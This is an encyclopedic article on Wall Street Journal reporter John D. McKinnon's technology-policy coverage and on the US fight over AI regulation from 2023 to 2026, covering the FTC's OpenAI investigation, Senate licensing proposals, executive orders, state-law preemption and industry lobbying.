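# John D. McKinnon's Wall Street Journal reporting on AI regulation in Washington

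## McKinnon's career and his technology coverage before 2023

John D. McKinnon is an American journalist who joined The Wall Street Journal in 1997 and moved to its Washington bureau in November 1999. He wrote about the Treasury, the White House and taxes before he turned to technology policy. That beat covers how Congress, the White House, the courts and regulatory agencies decide what technology companies may do, and how the companies try to influence those decisions. It grew to include artificial intelligence (AI) after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made AI a political subject. Much of the later argument over AI law first arose in disputes about search engines, social networks and online stores, including who pays when an online service causes harm and whether a state may write stricter rules than Congress has. McKinnon had covered those disputes for years before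 ChatGPT appeared.

McKinnon is a news reporter. The Journal's news staff and opinion pages work separately, under different editors, and its unsigned editorials express the view of its editorial board. An editorial against AI regulation is therefore not evidence of what McKinnon thinks about it. His articles show only what he and his editors chose to cover and whose arguments he included.

### Florida, the Treasury and the White House

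The Reporters Committee's *John D. McKinnon*, a short biography from his years on the tax beat, outlines his early career. McKinnon is from North Carolina and earned degrees in history and law at the state university in Chapel Hill. He also spent a year at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. He started at the News and Observer in Raleigh, then worked for the St. Petersburg Times from 1984 to 1992, in Tampa Bay and in Tallahassee, Florida's capital. He was also Tallahassee editor of the magazine Florida Trend and a writer and columnist for the Miami Herald. The Journal hired him in 1997 for its Florida regional edition, again in Tallahassee, so he already knew state government well when he began covering the federal government.

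McKinnon reported on the Treasury and the budget in Washington until late 2004, apart from six weeks back in Florida for the recount of the 2000 presidential vote. His subjects included Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Congress created. Like the technology companies he later covered, they were very large businesses with privileges written into federal law and lobbyists to defend them. He covered the White House during George W. Bush's second term and then tax and fiscal policy.

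### The technology beat and the regulators

By 2016 McKinnon was writing about telecommunications and technology. The Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, has a page titled *John McKinnon* that summarizes his articles, including several from that year on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and telecom carriers. Tom Wheeler, then the FCC's chairman, wanted cable companies to offer their programming through apps on other firms' devices. His plan threatened the set-top-box rental business, which by some estimates brought in $21 billion a year. McKinnon reported that cable and media companies might still block the plan despite Wheeler's extensive concessions. For this story and others about the agency, he relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

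In 2017 he covered the repeal of the net-neutrality rules under Wheeler's successor, Ajit Pai. The rules required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. An early version of Pai's plan would have moved enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Internet providers would pledge not to block traffic or sell faster delivery. If a provider broke its pledge, the FTC could pursue it for deceiving its customers.

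The plan is a fair guide to the FTC's powers and their limits. The agency can act against "unfair or deceptive" conduct in most industries and can sue over monopolies and mergers. It has no general authority to license a technology before sale, and writing a binding rule can take it years. It also shares antitrust work with the Justice Department. In 2019, according to a summary that the Benton Institute lists under McKinnon's name, the two agencies divided up the largest companies, with the FTC taking Facebook and Amazon and the department taking Google and Apple. The agreement did not hold, and McKinnon was soon reporting hostility over which agency could investigate what.

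In August 2022 the FTC began considering rules on online surveillance and lax data security. According to the Benton Institute's summary of McKinnon's report, the agency was looking at the use of algorithms to manipulate and leverage data, possible discrimination, and platforms that might be addictive to children. The FTC was therefore already considering automated systems about three months before ChatGPT's release and almost a year before the agency opened an investigation of OpenAI.

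### Amazon's lobbyists and the House antitrust bills

McKinnon wrote about technology companies' political activity as well as efforts to regulate them. In a 2017 article on Google's standing in Washington, also summarized by the Benton Institute, he described the company as having backed the losing side in the presidential election. Employees of its parent, Alphabet, had given $1.6 million to Hillary Clinton's campaign, about 80% more than employees of any other corporation. Alphabet's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, wore a "STAFF" badge at Clinton's election-night party.

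Amazon had taken a different approach, which McKinnon and his colleague Laura Stevens described in a 2018 article. They began with an old remark by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that he had once looked into putting the company's headquarters on an Indian reservation to save tax. By 2018, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, *How Amazon Became One of Washington's Most Powerful Players*, Bezos had a larger lobbying operation than Exxon Mobil or Walmart. Amazon wanted government business as well as light regulation. Its cloud-computing business held an estimated $1.5 billion in government contracts in 2017, and the company was pressing for a change in the law that would let government employees buy more of their supplies on its website. It spent $13 million on lobbying in 2017, according to Fortune's *Here's What Amazon Spent on Lobbying Washington Last Year* (2018), which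 was 15% more than the year before but small compared with the value of the contracts.

Three years later the companies were on the defensive. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee took up six antitrust bills, most of them aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and sat through the night to vote on them. McKinnon's account, which survives in summary as the Benton Institute's *Google, Facebook Pressure Falls Short as Antitrust Measures Advance in House Committee*, gives the votes and the content of the main measures:

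- The American Choice and Innovation Online Act, the centerpiece, passed by 24 votes to 20. It would have barred the biggest platforms from favoring their own products or discriminating among similar business users.
- The ACCESS Act passed by 25 to 19. It would have made the platforms let users take their data elsewhere and communicate with people on rival services, and it would have let the FTC set individual standards for each company.
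- Two less disputed bills raised the fees on corporate mergers and helped state attorneys general in procedural fights over antitrust cases.

Two other bills went further, targeting the companies' structure. One would have limited future acquisitions. The other would have let antitrust enforcers break up a company that owns a platform and also sells a competing service on it, according to Axios' *Key House committee clears antitrust bills in middle-of-night blitz* (2021).

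The companies lobbied to delay the bills. Mark Isakowitz, Google's head of government affairs, told the Journal that they would break services that consumers and small businesses liked. ITPro repeated his remark in *US antitrust bills designed to curb big tech pass House Committee stage*. McKinnon's headline described a defeat for the lobbying campaign, but his text was more cautious. He reported that the lobbying had slowed the committee, that no date was set for a vote of the full House, and that a harder fight was coming in the Senate. His caution proved right in December 2022, when he reported that Congress's year-end spending bill banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok from federal phones but left out the tough measures against the technology industry.

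### State privacy laws and the demand for one federal rule

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject altogether. McKinnon first covered preemption in telecommunications. When California adopted its own net-neutrality law in 2018, the Justice Department sued almost at once, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions argued that the federal government, not the states, should oversee the internet.

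Congress had the same dispute over data privacy. A 2018 California law gave consumers the right to stop companies from selling their data. In a 2019 article that the Benton Institute lists as *Partisan Rift Threatens Federal Data-Privacy Law*, McKinnon reported that Silicon Valley and its Republican allies were pushing for a national standard that would override such state rules. The prospects for a bill were fading as lawmakers split over how strictly the federal government should regulate the companies.

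A compromise is difficult because each side could lose from it. A weak federal law that overrides state laws would leave Californians with less protection than they already have, while one that leaves state laws in place would give companies another set of requirements on top of the states'. McKinnon also reported on a bipartisan privacy bill that gained ground at a House hearing in June 2022, and on objections from some industry representatives that could slow it down. The bill did not become law. In July 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was still calling for a single national standard in *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*. By then, more than 20 states had passed their own privacy laws. Supporters of the proposals since 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws have repeated the industry's side of this dispute.

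### Section 230, from the trade pact to the Supreme Court

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 came up more persistently in McKinnon's technology coverage than any other provision. It generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it lets them remove or restrict posts without becoming liable for doing so.

Internet companies wanted the same protection abroad and successfully lobbied for similar language in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, a trade pact signed in 2018. On December 4, 2019, McKinnon reported that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was trying to remove that language. Other outlets followed the story, and KVIA, a Texas television station, credited the Journal with reporting it first. Pelosi's spokesman, Henry Connelly, said Congress was considering changes to Section 230 and should not write it into trade agreements in the meantime.

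The two sides disagreed about whether the clause would restrict Congress. Axios' *Tech's liability shield becomes trade-deal flashpoint* (2019) quoted Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, who said it would not stop the United States from changing its own law. Rick Lane, a former Fox lobbyist who had worked to narrow Section 230, answered that Congress needed to be free to act. Petricone had the stronger argument on the narrow legal point, since Congress can always amend a statute. But an amendment that conflicted with the pact would have exposed the United States to complaints from its partners, which gave opponents of reform another argument. Record companies opposed the clause out of concern for their copyrights, and the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE opposed it out of concern about Airbnb. The clause stayed in the agreement.

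The next attempt to weaken the protection came from the White House. In May 2020 McKinnon reported on a draft executive order from President Donald Trump that, according to the Benton Institute's summary, would have made it easier for regulators to hold companies such as Twitter and Facebook liable for suspending users or deleting their posts. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use the powers they already have, and a later president can revoke it. It cannot rewrite a statute such as Section 230, so Trump's order could affect the law only through the agencies' interpretation of it.

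Early in 2019, McKinnon reported that Trump was preparing a series of executive orders to speed the development of AI and 5G, the fifth generation of wireless networks, as areas of competition with China. AI appeared in this coverage as a technology for the government to promote, and Congress took up the risks of chatbots four years later.

On January 12, 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, McKinnon reported Google's warning to the Supreme Court that a ruling against it could "upend the internet." The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State terrorists killed in Paris in 2015, had sued the company, alleging that its video site, YouTube, had recommended the group's videos. Fox Business' *Google says Supreme Court ruling could potentially upend the internet*, a fuller, unsigned version of the story with the same headline and opening as McKinnon's, describes both sides' arguments.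 The family accepted that Section 230 protects a site that merely publishes what others upload, but argued that a recommendation is the site's own statement and that the law does not protect material a website itself creates. Google replied that there is no meaningful distinction between the algorithms that recommend videos and those that rank search results, so a court could not expose one to liability without exposing the other.

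Google also predicted that if it lost, large sites would take down more lawful but controversial speech to be safe, and some small ones would stop filtering altogether, because trying to screen content can itself create liability. Halimah DeLaine Prado, its general counsel, called Section 230 the economic backbone of the internet. Google made these forecasts as a defendant with a great deal to lose, though the lower courts had sided with it on the law. The Supreme Court resolved the case that May without deciding what Section 230 covers. The family's distinction matters more for a chatbot than it did for YouTube, because a chatbot composes its answers rather than just passing on what users upload.

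### The 2024 cuts in the Washington bureau

On February 1, 2024, the Journal's editor in chief, Emma Tucker, announced a reorganization of the Washington bureau in a memo that Chris Roush published as *WSJ editor Tucker on DC layoffs* (2024). Tucker closed the bureau's business and US-China teams and moved their coverage to other parts of the newsroom. The bureau would focus on politics, policy, defense, law, intelligence and national security, with a new team for investigations and scoops.

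The staff union counted 17 reporters and columnists and at least 13 editors among those who lost their jobs. In a statement that Roush also published, it accused management of pressing other senior reporters to accept a layoff package or face a punishing performance plan. One of the 17 was McKinnon's fellow technology-policy reporter Ryan Tracy, who had covered antitrust legislation, privacy, industry lobbying and AI since 2019, according to Roush's *Tech policy reporter Tracy among the WSJ layoffs* (2024). The paper also lost Julie Bykowicz, who reported on political money, and Brody Mullins, a Pulitzer Prize winner. According to Talking Biz News' *How the WSJ layoff strategy in DC backfired*, the Journal told them they could apply for new posts, but both took severance.

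Neither Tucker's memo nor the union's statement names McKinnon. No reliable public source establishes whether he left the Journal in 2024 or at another time, or confirms his current position.

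## Congress, the FTC and the Biden White House, 2023 and 2024

Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate to create a licensing agency and the FTC had opened an investigation of his company. Both events were part of McKinnon's beat, but no AI article from 2023 or 2024 has been confirmed as his, although he may well have written several. The Journal's report on the FTC investigation is the most likely to be his.

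### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI

The Washington Post broke the story on July 13, 2023, reporting that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about how it handled the risks of its AI models (Zakrzewski, 2023, *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers*). The Journal confirmed the news, according to AllSides' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI under investigation by FTC* (2023). McKinnon and his colleague Ryan Tracy may have written the Journal's article, but the opening reproduced by the trade association America's Newspapers has no byline.

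That opening, in America's Newspapers' *ChatGPT comes under investigation by Federal Trade Commission*, leads with the FTC's inquiry into whether ChatGPT had harmed individuals by publishing false information about them. It then describes the investigation as a potential legal threat to a popular app. It contains nothing about competition with China, the context of McKinnon's AI reporting in 2019.

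The FTC had used a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that it issues before deciding whether to bring a case. The law firm Foley & Lardner counted 49 questions and 17 categories of documents. They covered several different harms:

- **False statements about people.** The FTC asked what complaints OpenAI had received about false or disparaging statements and what it had done to prevent them.
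- **Leaked data.** In March 2023 a bug had let some ChatGPT users see parts of other users' chat histories and payment details.
- **Training data.** The agency was examining OpenAI's collection of public data from the web, as Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues*, reported for the Associated Press (AP).
- **Advertising.** Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, found these requests particularly striking. The FTC wanted every public statement about the accuracy or limits of OpenAI's products, and any research into whether consumers understood them.

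The FTC's governing law sets different tests for "deceptive" and "unfair" practices. A company deceives customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The advertising requests fit the deception test well. If OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as more accurate than its own research showed, the FTC could have treated the gap as a broken promise, much as it would have treated an internet provider's broken pledge under Ajit Pai's net-neutrality plan. A false statement by ChatGPT about someone fits less easily, because that person may never have used ChatGPT and the usual remedy in American law is a private suit for defamation.

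The Journal's editorial board pressed this point the next day under the headline "Lina Khan's Artificial Intelligence." The board asked whether the same standard would apply to what The New York Times or ProPublica wrote about people, and it argued that Congress should decide how to regulate AI, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023). An industry representative made a similar objection in the Post. Khan, the FTC's chair, told a House committee that week that the agency had heard of libelous statements and of people's sensitive information appearing in answers to someone else's query. The board had a serious argument about defamation, but it did not rebut the FTC's case on the data leak or the advertising, which was stronger.

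Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT bot probed by FTC over consumer harms* (2023) reported, as background to the investigation, that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had filed a complaint in March asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was disappointed that the news had leaked. He promised to cooperate and said he was confident that the company followed the law.

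Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a law firm's briefing for clients, listed fines and a consent decree as possible results. A consent decree, which is a binding settlement about a company's future conduct, can matter more than an immediate fine because the FTC can generally seek penalties for breaking an order but not for a first deceptive practice. Neither came quickly, and *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (August 2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot work as promised, criticized the FTC for lagging on the investigation for over a year. It is unclear whether the agency ever closed the investigation.

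### Altman's request for a license

On May 16, 2023, two months before the demand arrived, Altman had asked for much stronger regulation. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the country needed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The FTC acts mostly after a product has reached the public, whereas a licensing agency could stop a company from building or releasing a model and could make safety standards a condition of the license.

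Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the idea within days. Tom Wheeler quoted both men at the start of an essay on how hard regulating AI would be (Wheeler, 2023). McKinnon had covered Wheeler's plan for set-top boxes in 2016, when Wheeler ran the FCC. The version of the essay published by the Brookings Institution, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, lists the challenges as the speed of AI development, what to regulate, and who should regulate it.

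*Washington Confronts a New AI Fight*, an item on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, records opposition to the proposal from the day after the hearing. A leading technology lobbyist found it "baffling," and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation called it "seriously flawed." Some civil-society groups disliked it because they feared that an industry with such skilled lobbyists would come to control a single agency set up to oversee it, as Zakrzewski explained on a Washington AI Network podcast (2023). Licensing can also protect established companies, since a large firm can afford an application more easily than a start-up can.

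People also disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. Altman tended to stress that superintelligent systems could turn against humanity. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House science official, told the AP that this fear was unfounded and distracted from existing problems. Hamilton placed his remark alongside the FTC investigation, which concerned privacy and false statements generated by a product already on sale. The two concerns are compatible but call for different laws. For example, testing a model's most dangerous abilities would not show whether its maker had advertised it honestly.

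### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed licensing in a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to disclose information about their training data and their models' limits. Congress would also make AI companies legally liable for harm and clarify that Section 230 does not protect them. That would have settled, for AI, the question the Supreme Court had left open in the Gonzalez case that May.

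At a hearing on September 12, the senators said they wanted to avoid repeating Congress's failure on social media. The tone was friendly, but the witnesses disagreed about what to regulate, as PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* shows. Smith supported licenses for "advanced AI in high-risk scenarios" and an emergency brake on AI that controls systems such as the electrical grid. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted to regulate only how AI is used. He said a medical model should need a license but one that sets the temperature of an apartment should not. He argued that the government could not control the creation of models, because a model fits on a USB drive and developers abroad would build whatever Americans did not.

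Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, wanted to apply existing product-liability and consumer-protection law to AI and to ban some uses, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. His proposal would have covered systems already in use. Dally's point about portability was a strong argument against controlling finished models, but a weaker one against controlling the training of the largest models, which takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center.

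Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to the framework's new agency and many mandates. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who said America had gone through the digital revolution without a federal internet agency. The magazine considered a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar softer, but still a huge regulatory effort. Congress enacted neither proposal.

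### Schumer's closed forums

The day after the hearing, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young. All senators could attend, but the press and public could not. Each guest had three minutes to speak before a moderated discussion.

DRG News (2024), a South Dakota outlet, published a guest list for September 13 with 22 names, just over half of them current or former technology executives. Ten were current executives, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two former executives were Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had been chief executives of Microsoft and Google. Three guests led labor unions, two led civil-rights organizations, and two represented the film and aerospace industries.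 The other three were Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

Schumer said afterward that he had asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that "every single person raised their hand." The question was easy to agree with, and the answers did not show what kind of oversight any of them would accept. Musk feared that humanity might lose control of advanced systems, while other people in the industry worried about how government oversight or the tracking of AI chips would affect their business.

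Senators were supposed to stay and learn at the forums, and closing the doors was a plausible way to encourage that. Zakrzewski noted that at ordinary hearings senators often come and go, hearing only the answers to their own questions, and that many play to the cameras. But closed forums meant that reporters had to reconstruct the discussion from congressional and company sources, who had their own reasons for describing it as they did. Zakrzewski also thought competition with China was the theme most likely to unite the two parties. Democrats might want rules on safety and discrimination, she said, but they would keep facing the question of whether those rules would hold American companies back.

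Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, published in Fortune within a week of the first forum, that people who gave such warnings often stood to gain from light regulation. That does not make the warnings false, and some people with no AI company to protect agreed with them. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, spoke at the October forum on research and development and then argued against legislating so soon in *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*.

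### Biden's executive order

The White House had meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made in July 2023 on safety testing and ways to mark AI-generated content. Zakrzewski pointed out that start-ups which had not signed could release similar models without marking what they generated.

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which turned part of this voluntary system into a legal duty. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national-defense purposes. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about:

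- their training plans, and how they protected the training from theft and attack;
- who owned the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do dangerous things.

Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level no publicly known model had then reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

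These duties were much weaker than the licensing requirement Altman had requested. A company had to report its test results but did not need the government's approval to release the model. Only Congress could have created a general licensing system. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Some Republicans objected even to the reporting duties. A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI," at which the R Street Institute defended the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s. In its written testimony, the institute noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and cited a Journal headline about Europe regulating its way to last place. The comparison suggests that regulation held European companies back, but Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language and national law, so the difference in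 company size does not isolate the effect of regulation.

### The Senate road map and its critics

After nine forums, Schumer's group published its road map on May 15, 2024. Its most definite goal was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense, although the AP story that DRG News carried gave the figure as $32 billion over three years. The senators also recommended new testing standards, transparency requirements and studies of AI's effect on jobs. They left it to the Senate's committees to write the laws.

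Groups that wanted tighter safeguards and civil-rights protections said the senators had deferred too much to industry. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said investment and innovation were not enough without guardrails. Alix Dunn, a senior adviser at the research group AI Now, doubted that the closed sessions with chief executives had brought the country "even an inch closer to meaningful government action."

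The senators replied that they had tried to balance innovation and safeguards and that the country had to act quickly to keep its lead. Heinrich said the road map contained guardrails, including protections for creative workers and for jobs that only humans should do. Young had said before the first forum that he wanted Congress to act, but only as broadly as circumstances required. The critics had the better case on the document itself, because a committee can vote on a spending target, but a recommendation to consider transparency rules does not specify which companies must disclose what, or what happens if they refuse.

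The senators' defense was stronger on politics, because a licensing agency had little chance if lawmakers could not agree on disclaimers for political ads. On the day the senators published the road map, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. One would have created voluntary guidelines for state election offices. The other two, which would have banned deceptive content and required disclaimers on political ads, won no Republican votes. Republicans objected that the bills threatened free speech and would usurp states that were already acting. The objection about states reversed the argument that industry's Republican allies had made about state privacy laws.

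While Congress deliberated, the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, Henshall (2024) reported in TIME in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying of all kinds, but the required disclosures do not show how much of it concerned AI. Henshall also found that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but sought something different in private meetings.

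In May 2024 the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were also stepping up their visits to lawmakers, Axios (2024) reported. Y Combinator wanted support for open-source AI and rules that would force bigger firms to make their products work with those of smaller rivals. Andreessen Horowitz attacked the influence of the largest AI companies in a Journal op-ed, which was separate from the news coverage to which McKinnon contributed.

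Later that year, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described the industry's campaign as a success, citing lawmakers and lobbyists who pointed out that no bill to regulate AI had advanced. The Congress that heard Altman call for licensing ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI safety law.

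## Trump's orders, industry lobbying and the fight over state laws, 2025 and 2026

No AI article from 2025 or 2026 is known to carry McKinnon's byline. Other Wall Street Journal reporters covered the subject as it became a fight between the White House, Congress and the states. Amrith Ramkumar, who writes about technology policy, reported with Brian Schwartz in August 2025 on a new Silicon Valley political fund. The columnist Tim Higgins wrote about President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. In March 2025, the Journal had moved its technology coverage into a Technology & Media group in New York under Sarah Krouse, according to a memo from Emma Tucker published in *WSJ cuts tech staff, creates tech and media team* (Roush, 2025).

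The authorship of some Journal stories is uncertain. For example, the National Association of Manufacturers' news summary *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order* relies on a June 2026 Journal report but does not name the reporters.

### From licenses to the race with China

Two years after asking one Senate committee for a licensing agency, Sam Altman told another on May 8, 2025, that requiring government approval before an AI release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

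OpenAI had already set out its new position in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan. The company warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were catching up and that hundreds of pending state bills could slow American firms. It proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government on security in return for protection from state rules on the most advanced models. Google also asked Washington to override the states' differing rules on such models, and it too presented AI policy as a contest for global leadership.

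The companies still supported some federal rules, but their priorities had changed. In 2023 licensing was a distant prospect, so they could endorse it without consequence. By 2025 Colorado had passed a broad AI law, and California's legislature had passed a safety bill, which the governor vetoed. Trump, now president again, wanted to hear about winning. He had revoked Biden's AI order, and he called for the national plan soon afterward.

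Trump released his AI plan in July 2025. It listed more than 90 federal actions on infrastructure, innovation and international policy, CIO Dive reported. "America is the country that started the AI race," Trump said at the event. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then his AI and cryptocurrency adviser, also described a global competition that the United States had to win. Hendrix and Lennett (2026) identify deregulation and preempting state rules as two of the administration's main ways of trying to win it in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*.

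### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt at preemption in May 2025 by adding a moratorium to Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, that treat AI like any other technology. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained the provision as it moved through Congress. The House passed the package on May 22 by one vote.

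Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter opposing the moratorium. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI Laws* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) describes the bills at risk, which included bans on algorithmic bias and labeling rules for AI-generated material.

Using a budget bill created a further problem in the Senate, where such a bill can pass with a simple majority but cannot include provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states would risk losing funds if they enforced their AI laws. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She said the original provision "could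 allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* quotes her remark as evidence that the issue need not divide the parties.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise failed. But the vote showed that few senators wanted to defend a ban on state laws without a federal law to replace them.

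### One national rule or fifty

The industry argues for preemption on the grounds that a developer normally trains one model and offers it across the country. If states set different tests or reporting duties, the developer must either track them all or follow the strictest everywhere, which in effect lets one large state regulate the whole country. At a September 2025 hearing whose title included the question of whether the country faced "Californication," Thierer (2025) urged a House Judiciary subcommittee to act promptly on a national framework.

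The states replied that Congress had passed nothing to replace their laws. Under the moratorium, residents would have lost protections for ten years with no guarantee of a federal statute. Supporters said the pause would give Congress time to write one, but it would also have removed much of the pressure to do so, because companies would already have the relief they wanted.

The argument for uniformity is strongest for rules on how developers build and test a model, because the model is the same product in every state. It is weaker for rules on how employers use AI to screen applicants or how chatbots interact with children. States already regulate employment and consumer protection differently, and businesses cope with the differences. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the 2026 bills distinguished between these two kinds of rules.

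States meanwhile kept legislating. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that by June 2026 state lawmakers had backed away from some of their broadest proposals, several of which governors had vetoed as too hard on the industry. They returned with narrower bills on children's use of chatbots, AI in the workplace and preventing catastrophes.

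### What the companies spent

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. In the first half of 2025, while the moratorium was taking shape, three of the main AI developers reported approximately these amounts:

| Company | January–March 2025 | April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $8 million | $5.8 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $620,000 |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $910,000 |

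In those six months Meta spent more than Amazon had in the whole of 2017, but Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on children's online safety and privacy. The forms list the issues and bills a company raised and the chambers or agencies it contacted, but not which side it took. Anthropic's spending rose fastest in the table, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, so counting all this money as support for preemption would misrepresent the company's position.

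The quarterly reports also leave out donations to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Those donations appear in separate filings with the election regulator. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Ramkumar and Schwartz described, began with more than $100 million in commitments, many times what OpenAI reports for lobbying in a year. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules*, contrasted Brockman's support for a group trying to preempt state laws with the words of OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, who called the state-by-state route to regulation "reverse federalism." In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

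Companies can also gain influence by funding travel. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Some of the aides worked for leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. The trip gave the companies long, informal access to people who were drafting a bill, though it does not prove that anyone changed the bill as a result.

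### The defense bill and the December order

Republicans tried again in November 2025, when House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Quinlan (2025) covered the effort in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump endorsed it online on November 18. The next day the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published Alvarez's (2025) critique, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, which used the summer's defeat as a guide to the new attempt. Members of both parties resisted again, and the leaders left the provision out of the final bill in December.

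On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose the federal broadband money left over after they had paid to build networks. The Senate had rejected a similar link between broadband money and state AI laws five months earlier.

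The order did not cancel any state law. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court must then find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote within days that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces EPIC's objections through each later step. Butler was right about the president's formal powers, but a lawsuit or a threat to withhold money can influence a legislature long before a judge rules.

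Colorado is the best example of the fight over state laws. Its 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which left the administration's legal theory untested. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits added to the pressure for a new law but were not the only cause. Polis had signed the original with reservations, and the legislature had already delayed it.

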